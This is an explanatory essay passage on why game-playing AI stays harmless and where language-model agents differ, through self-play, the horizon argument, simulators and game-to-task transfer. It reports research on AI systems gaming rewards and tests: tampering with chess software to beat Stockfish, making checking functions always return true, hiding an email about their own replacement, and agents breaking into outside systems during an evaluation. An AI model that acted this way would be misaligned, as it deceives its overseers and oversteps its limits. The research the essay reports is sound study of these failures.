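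Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts and tells it to raise this year's profit. The agent could win a customer worth $1 million in profit this year, or it could cancel maintenance, which saves $2 million this year but leads to $5 million of repairs the next. The second plan raises this year's profit more but leaves the owners $3 million worse off, so the objective doesn't exactly match the owners' interests. Chess doesn't have this problem, because checkmate wins the game and nothing that happens later can change the result.

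Counting ten years of profit with every cost included would fix that flaw, because the agent would then keep up the maintenance. But profit would also rise if the agent got a rival's licence revoked on false evidence, or delayed an order to shut it down until a lucrative deal had closed. The accounts would record these gains correctly, but the agent would have made them by interfering with things the owners never meant it to interfere with.

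This is another case of an inexact objective, since the owners care about more than profit. A complete enough objective would make confinement unnecessary, but it would have to correctly score everything the agent could affect, including the courts, the rival's staff and the agent's own off switch. The objective of chess can leave these out and still be exact, because no chess move affects them.

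Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, created small office scenarios for both failures. In one, a language model records sales on the last day of the quarter. It doesn't have enough valid sales to meet its quota, but it could meet the quota by other means, such as logging a colleague's sale as its own. The quota is an inexact measure of sales because it counts entries. In the other scenario, an assistant sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore, and one message suggests replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers checked whether the model hid that message more often than a matching one about replacing a different tool. The assistant's own replacement is outside the sorting task but can affect how well the assistant does it.

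Every leading model the researchers tested exploited the measure of success at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The sales quota setting had one of the three highest rates of exploitation, but a direct instruction not to log invalid sales brought its rate close to zero. The researchers point out that such instructions will work less well in practice, because nobody can list every exploit in advance.

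### The boat race

The best-known case of an inexact objective comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. In 2016, OpenAI was using it to test reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn more reward. People understand the aim of the game as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a system that scored well would also race well.

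According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

Circling was a sound way to earn the reward the agent was given. If each of the three targets is worth r points and a lap of the lagoon takes t seconds, circling earns 3r/t points a second for as long as the game lasts, while the route to the finish has a limited number of targets. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for progress that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". The simplest version assigns every state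 a number Φ(s) and gives a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. The rewards over a whole route sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so a loop that returns to its starting point earns nothing, whereas the boat earned points from the targets on every lap.

If designers rewarded a chess program for captures, it might prolong a won game to take more pieces. DeepMind's search-free chess network had a milder form of this problem. It could delay finishing won games because its training gave every forced mate the same score, however many moves it took.

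OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game but worried about the same fault elsewhere. The designers had got the objective badly wrong and the agent pursued it skilfully, but the worst result was a simulated boat on fire. A game's objective can therefore be inexact without causing harm.

Researchers now call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and most language model training leaves room for it. Developers train on stand-ins for what they want, such as user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). Models can also satisfy plain instructions in unintended ways. In the tic-tac-toe experiments of *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models told not to lose often avoided losing by quitting the game.

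Even a request about chess can be inexact when it asks for something other than playing a game. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a chess engine written in CSS, a language for styling web pages. Codex's early drafts used an existing Python library for the rules and move generation, and used CSS only to draw the board. The paper attributes this mostly to the request, which had not ruled out borrowing, and notes that agents can follow such a constraint when the user states it.

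How often this happens depends heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30 per cent on research engineering. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems oversell their work and hide its gaps, mostly on larger and harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. Chess is at the opposite extreme, since a few lines of code can verify a checkmate.

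### CoinRun and goals that fail to generalise

A system can learn the wrong goal even when people specify the right reward, which they failed to do in the boat race. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts on the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned points (10), so the reward matched the intended goal exactly. During training, though, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall.

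After training the agent, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

The agent went for the coin far more reliably when 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of each level, and this was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent still failed in the same way after training on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps with the coin always on the right.

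Either "go right" or "go to the wall" could explain the agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test which it had learned. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The value network, which estimated future reward and was trained alongside the agent's policy network, gave its highest scores just in front of the wall. In 950 test images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those scores. An exact reward for reaching the coin had thus produced a policy network with the goal of going right and a value network with the goal of reaching the wall.

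Sometimes the training doesn't favour one right answer. The researchers trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward never distinguished the two.

Langosco and colleagues also wanted to separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence. They compared two explanations of a path τ that an agent takes. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, which gives the path the probability

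p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is how plausible each reward was beforehand and the sum runs over possible rewards. The rival explanation treats the agent as a mere device that follows some fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went efficiently to the place where the goal used to be came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. One that got stuck when its starting point moved came out at 0.07.

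Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent with a wrong goal can use all its skill to reach a bad state, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. In CoinRun, the worst state their agent could reach was the right-hand end of the level. DeepMind's chess network looks more like the incompetent agent when it plays Chess960, where its strength collapses and it shows no sign of aiming at anything new.

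### Language models told to beat a chess engine

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, suspected that language models trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems would get around obstacles even when people didn't want them to. In early 2025 it asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for any of them to beat by playing chess, on a computer whose contents they could alter.

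TIME reported the results in February 2025. Without any hint from the researchers, two of the models tried to win by tampering with the game. In *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, Klein describes what happened when the prompt changed.

| Model | Tried to tamper, no hint | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% | succeeded in 6% of trials |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% | never succeeded |
| o1, o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0% | newer than o1-preview |
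| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost never | over two-thirds after a hint |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 0% | |

The hint given to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was that their opponent, the chess engine Stockfish, was exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion". Just calling Stockfish "powerful" also raised the rates of cheating. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote in its notes that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

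The researchers told TIME to treat the percentages as approximate, because companies change their models without notice. The study left out early trials of o1-preview, which had shown higher rates. Those rates then fell, perhaps because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. R1's success rate may be understated, because heavy demand on DeepSeek's service kept the team from giving the model as much time to think.

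In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who thought it wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it used the means available. Nobody had told the models to make only legal moves. Programmers routinely alter positions when they test chess engines, and a model with full access to a computer and an unbeatable opponent might reasonably take the exercise for a similar puzzle. López adds that disobeying an explicit instruction to follow the rules would have been a real alignment problem.

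This criticism weakens any inference from the study to the models' motives, but it doesn't affect the point about confinement, and in a way supports it. Bergstrom's "means available" included more than chess moves, so the objective that confines Stockfish to the board did not confine the language models. The objective also became less exact. The rules of chess determine precisely who has won a game played by those rules, but once a player can alter the software that keeps the record, the record is only a stand-in for winning, like the points in the boat race.

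Palisade repeated the test with o3, a later OpenAI model, and found a larger effect. *Every Model Cheats* reports the effect in 88 per cent of runs. Palisade has since written that behavioural research of this kind mostly yields existence proofs, which show that a model can do something under some conditions but reveal much less about when or why it does so.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) clarified the role of the prompt by rerunning a newer chess test by Dean Valentine, in which models could get help from a chess engine during the game. The original prompt asked models to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do unaided. With that prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 6 of 20. After the researchers changed one sentence to describe the test as one of chess ability "with other players", Astra's count fell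 to 3 and Fable's to 0.

Much of the cheating in the impossible version was therefore a response to an impossible request, as the critics had suspected, but some models still tried to cheat when the task was fair. In CheatBench's own games of chess and Go, the model starts from a favourable position against another language model and can expect to win without cheating. Grok 4.7 tried to cheat in every game, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93 per cent, GPT-6 Sol in 82 per cent and Astra in 25 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 2 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did.

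Phan and colleagues also ran a test close to the one López had asked for, adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt. In chess, Astra and Fable then stopped cheating entirely, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87 per cent of games. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for Gemini's continued cheating. It also poorly explains one run in another part of the benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for an assessment of its abilities. Claude wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened the file in its next step.

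Not cheating at board games is weak evidence that an agent won't cheat at other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the games but had one of the highest cheating rates across the whole benchmark. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not use the planted opportunities to cheat.

The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of those opportunities and took fewer of the ones they found. Earlier systems were apparently confined partly because they were bad at exploring their environment. That limit disappears as models improve, whereas a chess engine can choose only legal moves no matter how good it gets at chess.

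### Whether reward hacking spreads

The boat agent could not carry its exploit over to anything outside the game. A language model that learns to exploit faulty tests in training later uses the same network to write code, answer email and run experiments, so it matters whether the habit spreads to those tasks.

Exploiting the measure of success seems to spread to other tasks that allow it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, largely mathematics and code. In every pair, the trained version exploited its tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was about 300 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere, so the effect was strongest close to the training material. The researchers could not tell whether the models had learned from exploits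 that training had rewarded, or whether training in reasoning was enough by itself. Some of the models before reinforcement learning were also too weak to reach the point in the harder settings where they could exploit anything.

Models do exploit flaws in their tests during training. MIRI, the research institute that published Rogero's overview, reproduces private reasoning from OpenAI models in training. In these excerpts, the models decide to make a checking function always return "true" or to skip the real computation because the tests won't detect it.

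The evidence on worse misbehaviour is mixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite several experiments in which rewarding certain exploits led to more harmful conduct, including work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on reward hacking in realistic training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list sabotage of code and oversight, and deception about tool use, among the effects. Phan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on deliberately vulnerable tasks. In simulated tests, the resulting agent attacked outsiders' computer systems to get a higher reward.

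*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found much less misalignment. Versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned to exploit coding tasks both scored 0 per cent on the study's main measure of misaligned answers. The researchers then used three tests of deception to look for subtler effects, and concluded overall that reward hacking causes "some misaligned behaviors". In GPT-4o they also found more activity in an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona, even though the model gave no misaligned answers on the main measure.

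A score of zero may be weaker evidence than it appears, because the misbehaviour can depend on the setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour behind triggers in the context, so that a model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when the right cue appears. On balance, the experiments show that reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour under some kinds of training, but not that it usually does.

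Actual incidents have been more serious than anything in a chess test. Phan and colleagues summarise OpenAI's account of a 2026 incident in which agents being evaluated with reduced safeguards broke into research infrastructure and then into a separate company, Hugging Face. OpenAI named reward gaming as a contributing factor. Nothing about the test confined the agents' pursuit of its objective to the test environment.

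### Why a chess engine is harmless

An exact objective cannot be what makes game-playing systems harmless. The boat had an inexact objective and the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from an exact one, yet neither could hurt anybody because both were confined to a game. The Palisade experiment is close to the reverse case, since both players had the same objective but behaved differently. Stockfish, by far the better player, only played chess, while some of the language models, which had little chance of beating it, tried to tamper with the software.

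Stockfish uses search and DeepMind's chess network doesn't, but both are harmless because they can only choose legal chess moves. Every branch of Stockfish's search is a sequence of legal moves, so a longer search can find a better sacrifice but never a way to disable the opponent. The network's lack of search makes it no safer than Stockfish, and its harmlessness isn't evidence about whether other systems without search are safe.

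Search could matter more for an agent that isn't confined, because simulating many courses of action with a good model of the world may turn up harmful ones that nobody trained it to take. But agents can also go wrong without search. The CoinRun agents were feedforward networks that went straight from the image to an action, and they still pursued the wrong goal competently. Langosco and colleagues stress that this failure doesn't require a network to have learned any internal process of optimisation.

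The closest evidence from language models is about how long they reason before acting, which is at best a rough analogue of search. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared exploited their tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models had their highest exploitation rates, or tied their highest, with no reasoning.

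A chess engine is confined by the set of actions it can choose between. Connecting Stockfish to the internet would not change its behaviour, because it cannot represent or select anything except a chess move. A language model, however, produces text, which a harness can turn into any command that the computer accepts.

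## Unlimited cheap simulation

A game of chess changes nothing outside the board, so a chess engine is harmless. It also means a computer can run the whole game by itself, which makes chess very easy to practise. A simulator is a program that takes a situation and an action and works out what happens next, and the rules of chess are enough to write one. Most work has no exact simulator, so a learner has to practise on real customers and real money, or on an imitation that may be wrong.

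### What a simulator gives a learner

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built shortly before AlphaZero, started with random moves and learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a first training run of 4.9 million games in about three days.

Before each move in those games, the program ran 1,600 simulations. At around 150 moves a game, that came to roughly a trillion simulations over the three-day run. Because all the simulations for a move started from the same board, the program could compare two moves with everything else held equal. By contrast, a shop that raised its prices in March cannot go back to the first of the month and try lower prices on the same customers.

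AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Its earliest games were nonsense, but bad play did no harm. A hospital could not train surgeons from scratch by trial and error, because their early mistakes would injure patients. The rules of Go also determined who had won each game, so the training needed no human judge.

A player that doesn't search still needs a simulator, but mostly during training, while a player that searches also needs one before every move. In DeepMind's own tournament, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, against 5,185 for the full program.

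### How much practice the champions had

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the 2017 preprint on AlphaZero, gives similar totals for its three games. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, had the largest total, about 45,000 years of practice play (OpenAI, 2019). In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy a building in each other's base, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units.

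| Program | Game | Self-play | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | Go | 4.9 million games | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million games | 40 days |
| AlphaZero | chess | 44 million games | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero | shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million games | 34 hours |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | about 45,000 years | 10 months |

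At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years is about 500 million games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the practice games ran at about half normal speed, because this let the machines run more than twice as many at once. Playing 250 years of games a day at that speed takes about 180,000 simultaneous games.

Suppose a company wanted to train an AI on month-long projects in the same way. A million projects would take about 83,000 years of experience, nearly twice OpenAI Five's total, and would still give the learner only a fifth as many episodes as AlphaGo Zero had in three days. The company could in principle run the projects side by side, as OpenAI did with exact copies of Dota 2, but nobody can make 180,000 copies of a company's customers, suppliers and staff.

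Even with this much practice, OpenAI Five learned only part of the game. Its matches allowed 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI spent several weeks training it with as many as 25, and it reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the added heroes, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the championship match. The game's publisher also kept changing the rules. OpenAI adapted the existing network more than twenty times and kept training it. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting from scratch after each change would have taken 40 months instead of ten.

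### The horizon argument

Long tasks pose a further problem because a failed attempt may teach the learner almost nothing. Barak and Edelman make this point in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* as part of a wider case against loss-of-control scenarios.

Suppose a system takes H actions in a row and receives a reward only at the end. H is the horizon. If each action has a probability p of leading to a dead end, from which nothing can rescue the attempt, the chance of getting through is

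(1 − p)^H,

which shrinks exponentially as H grows.

If p is 1 per cent and each step takes four minutes, 250 steps take about two working days and 2,500 steps take about a month. About one in 12 of the 250-step attempts succeeds, compared with about one in 80 billion of the 2,500-step attempts. At a month per attempt, the learner would need nearly 7 billion years of experience on average to see its first success on the longer task. Until then, every attempt earns a reward of zero, whether it goes wrong at step 3 or step 2,400.

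Barak and Edelman think AlphaZero escaped this problem partly because chess allows few moves at each turn and partly because a program can reset the game to an earlier position. By the same arithmetic, resets greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the learner can save the situation after every 250 steps, check that it is sound, and restart from there whenever a later step goes wrong. Each stretch then takes about 12 tries, so all ten take about 120 short attempts instead of 80 billion long ones. Barak and Edelman point out that in the real world nobody can go back and try again from the same position.

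They infer that developers will train powerful AI systems mostly on objectives that cover a short span of actions, even if the systems later work on longer tasks. They present their claims as more likely true than false, and wrote when GPT-3 was current.

### Why systems can still learn long tasks

OpenAI Five learned to beat the world champions, choosing about 20,000 actions in a typical game. If each action had carried a 1 per cent risk of a dead end, it would have survived only about one game in 10^87.

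Self-play explains much of this. When a program plays a copy of itself, one of them wins no matter how badly both play or how long the game lasts, so about half of all attempts succeed from the start of training. By contrast, a beginner might fail every attempt at a month-long project.

The learner still has to determine which of its 20,000 actions contributed to a win. OpenAI made this easier with intermediate rewards. A win earned every hero on the team 5 points, but the program also earned points for gold, experience and damage to enemy buildings, and lost a point whenever one of its heroes died. People who knew the game chose these amounts at the start of the project. They set a small penalty for killing an enemy hero because the gold and experience from a kill already earned a large reward.

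In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed every reward except the one for winning or losing. The program learned much more slowly but still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached 155 on the team's rating scale, where random play scores 0 and the hand-written program about 100. The version that beat the world champions scored 254 after far more training.

The team also tested how far ahead the rewards could lie. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. If each step lasts T seconds, rewards count over a horizon of roughly

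T / (1 − γ).

OpenAI Five acted every 0.133 seconds, and its usual discount factor (γ) of 0.9993 gave it a horizon of about three minutes. When the researchers lengthened a trained copy's horizon, it won more games, up to the longest setting they tried, which was 12 minutes, or about 5,400 actions. OpenAI Five picked each action without search, in one pass through a network that carried a memory of the game so far. Its results are therefore better evidence than search-free chess that a system can learn far-sighted behaviour without planning during play. However, it practised in a simulator, and few long tasks have a comparable one.

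Developers of language models usually start from imitation, which lowers p before reinforcement learning begins. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned an open base model into an agent that can use tools, write code and search the web. The team first trained the model to imitate about 9 million worked examples, then trained it by trial and error. In most of the later stages, the team dropped tasks that the model always or never solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks is a practical application of the horizon argument, because a task that the model never completes gives it no success to learn from.

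Results in Go show that a system can learn without imitating humans when simulation is plentiful. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero through self-play and a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. The second network predicted those moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of self-play.

Error recovery also weakens the argument, because p counts only errors that ruin the whole attempt. An agent that makes mistakes in 1 per cent of its steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, has a fatal error rate of 0.1 per cent.

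| Chance of a fatal error per step | 250 steps survived | 2,500 steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | about 1 in 80 billion |
| 0.1% | 78% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 78% |

If an agent makes fatal errors a tenth as often, it can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Programming tools help because tests reveal many mistakes soon after they happen and version control lets an agent undo them. In other work, mistakes can be harder to undo or detect. An agent can't take back an email to a customer, and it may not learn for months that it negotiated a bad contract.

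The exponential formula is correct for a fixed p, so it holds for a beginner with no intermediate rewards, no examples to imitate and no way to repair mistakes. Few developers train a system under those conditions, but the remedies have drawbacks. Worked examples have to come from someone who can already do the task, and intermediate rewards are proxies for success that a system may learn to exploit, as the boat in CoastRunners did.

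### Weaknesses that self-play missed

Playing millions of games does not guarantee that a program has encountered every kind of position. After the championship, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five for four days, partly to find out whether people could exploit it. The program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Excluding the many games that opponents quit early lowers the figure only to about 99 per cent. But 29 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

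Researchers found a much more serious weakness in KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human and learned mainly through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how they trained a second program solely to beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second program gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo doesn't defend the group until it is too late.

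Giving KataGo more time to search did not remove the weakness. The attack could still beat it when it ran 10 million simulations per move, more than 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero ran per move in training. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

Self-play could explain such a gap, because the training games contain only positions that the program and its copies tend to reach. If neither side ever builds and attacks a large ring, nothing corrects the network's evaluation of rings, however many games they play. A search that relies on the same evaluation can repeat the mistake. Elo ratings would not reveal the mistake, because they summarise results against opponents who don't know the attack.

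KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training, and in February 2024 they added positions from two further attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one of the researchers' earlier attackers, after some more training, learned to make a larger, oblong ring. It won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move.

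The extra training helped, since the original attack had done better against the undefended program. The researchers think the training made attacks harder to carry out and may have narrowed their range. But after more than a year of repairs, a program that no human could beat by ordinary play was still losing more than half its games to an attacker that relied on one trick. The defenders could also test each repair in a perfect simulator. People who find a comparable weakness in an AI that does office work would have to look for other weaknesses with far less testing.

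### Nim

The children's game of Nim is simpler than Go and takes even less compute to simulate, yet self-play can fail at it more completely. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last match wins. Mathematicians have known the perfect strategy for over a century. It involves writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

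In binary, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 matches are 011, 100 and 101. The fours column contains two 1s, the twos column one, and the ones column two. Removing two matches from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101. The columns now contain two, zero and two 1s, all even numbers, so the opponent is in a losing position.

The rule depends on parity, whether a count is odd or even. Adding one match to any of those heaps turns the lost position back into a won one, although the two positions look almost identical. In chess, similar positions often have similar values, which helps a network generalize from one position to another.

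In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that adjusting the training settings did little to help. Self-play is hard to start because, if the value network's estimates on a large board are close to random, they give search almost no useful information. Zhou and Riis add that the difficulty goes beyond learning parity, because the errors compound during training.

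Training can work on small boards. According to Queen Mary University of London, where Riis teaches, the programs had blind spots even after heavy training, and their predictions approached random guessing as the board grew. A program can therefore play competitively while missing the best move in many positions. Riis concludes that strong performance does not prove that a system has learned the principle behind a game.

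Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. Sprague and Grundy proved that every position in such a game is equivalent to a Nim heap, so the problem may extend well beyond Nim. But the problem lies with one way of learning. A few lines of code that apply the binary rule play Nim perfectly, and the researchers suggest giving future systems more abstract representations of this kind.

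### Simulators for office and software work

An imperfect simulator can still be useful. OpenAI trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation to turn a block, and the physical hand could then do it too. For software work, isolated copies of a computer are even closer to a game's simulator. A developer can start thousands of identical copies, let an agent work in each, score the results with tests and discard the copies. If an agent deletes every file, the developer can replace that copy in a few seconds.

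This doesn't work for a company's private systems or for irreversible operations, so developers have begun to train language models to imitate the environment. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents two such models, which cover seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Each model receives a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, and predicts what the agent would see next.

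In one example, the instructions describe a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, and the agent tries to install a large software package on it. The model has to simulate a completed download, then an unpacking failure with the right error message, and a full disk if the agent then checks. In another example, the agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone and the model predicts the checkout screen.

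The Qwen Team trained its models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, then used them to simulate thousands of environments for a separate agent to practise in. The agent improved more than it could have by training in real environments alone. The team credits this partly to its control over the simulator, which it could instruct to return incomplete search results, forcing the agent to search again. It says cost was not the main reason for building the simulator.

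The second use was to train the agent itself to predict what environments do before it learned to act in them. This raised its performance on seven benchmarks, including tests of command-line work, software repair, function calling and web search. Most of those benchmarks resemble environments the model had trained on, so the result is narrower than transfer from a game to an office would be.

An agent that doesn't search may still contain a world model. The team cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned one. The agent could use this model to choose well in one pass, without running it forward to compare plans.

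Unlike a chess simulator, a language model that simulates an environment can make mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such mistakes affect agents' success. They trained models to simulate text-based environments, let agents complete tasks inside the simulation, and replayed the same actions in the real environment. They then divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the success rate of agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that working in the simulation did not lower the agents' success rate.

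| Environment | Exact predictions of the next step | Ratio of replayed to direct success |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

These figures are for a simulator with 7 billion parameters, averaged over seven agents. The first three environments have fixed rules and a limited set of possible situations. In WebShop, where search results vary widely, the agents' success rate fell by about a third. GPT-5 completed 51 per cent of its shopping tasks in the real environment, but only 31 per cent of its replayed attempts succeeded.

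However, the losses are smaller than expected from the horizon formula. If every wrong prediction in WebShop had made the plan fail, fewer than one plan in ten would have lasted ten steps. Evidently, many wrong predictions did not harm the plan.

Simulators of this kind can also provide part of the benefit of a reset. Li and colleagues had agents test high-stakes actions in the simulator before taking them for real, which prevented some irreversible failures. The benefit depended on how varied the simulator's training data was. A simulator trained on routine orders has little relevant data for predicting what happens when a supplier goes bankrupt, which is when a business would most want to test its actions first.

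### Proofs and research proposals

The result of a task can matter more than simulating it. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean gives an exact result. It accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the ones before.

A system that gets 1 per cent of its lines wrong would almost never write a 2,500-line proof correctly in one go. But a proof checker can reject a faulty line as soon as it appears, and the system can then try another. A long proof also breaks into smaller results, called lemmas, which the checker can confirm separately. A proved lemma stays proved whatever happens later, though it may turn out to be useless, whereas gold in Dota 2 is only an estimate of progress towards winning. Proof with a checker therefore offers nearly everything that a game simulator does, including failure without lasting consequences and a return to any earlier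 point, even for problems that nobody has solved before.

Nobody has a way to check automatically which research is worth doing. Barak and Edelman count a scientific paper among the products that people can evaluate on their own merits. A commenter on their essay objected that science also depends on long-term plans, and gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Hamilton had outlined a way to prove it, but it was not obvious that the outline would be useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. A proof checker could in principle confirm each step of the finished proof, but Hamilton could not have used one to find out whether his outline was worth pursuing.

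To learn to judge research proposals, a system would need many proposals whose results are known. Finding out how good a proposal is means carrying it out, which can take months or years. Expert opinion is quicker to collect but is only a proxy for that result.

Developers already treat exact checks and judges' opinions differently when they train language models. Chang and colleagues mostly put tasks with checkable results early in Rufus-Air's training and left open-ended answers, which another model judged, until last. They did this to give the model less time to learn to exploit an unreliable judge. The finished model outperformed the official release built on the same base model on every benchmark they reported except creative writing.

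## Whether skill gained in games carries over to other work

Games offer almost unlimited practice with exact results, which most work does not, so developers would gain a lot if a system could learn a skill in games and use it elsewhere. DeepMind's chess network accepts only chess positions, so nobody can test whether its skill carries over to other work. But a language model that plays a game in text can also take a mathematics exam.

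### Language models trained on games

Several research teams have trained language models on games with reinforcement learning and then tested them on other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the arcade game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) used 100 small games, including mazes, arcade games and dungeon exploration. Almost any extra training can change a model's exam scores, so each team also trained control models.

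| Training games | Starting model | Outside test | Before | After | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, negotiation | Qwen3-4B-Base | eight exams, six of them in mathematics | 34.0% | 44.5% | 39.7% (imitated a larger model's games) |
| Snake | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | mathematics, geometry and block problems with pictures | 49.1% | 62.3% | 49.4% (random moves marked as correct) |
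| 100 small games | Qwen3.5-4B | Reasoning Gym, a set of computer-generated puzzles | 56.0% | 63.5% | 62.3% (trained on mathematics problems) |

Liu and colleagues' model played both sides of every game and was rewarded only for the final result. The control in the table learned from 25,000 games played by a larger model and gained a little over half as much. Another control trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It went from never winning to winning 62.5 per cent of its games, but its exam scores levelled off. The team concluded that it had learned to exploit that one opponent.

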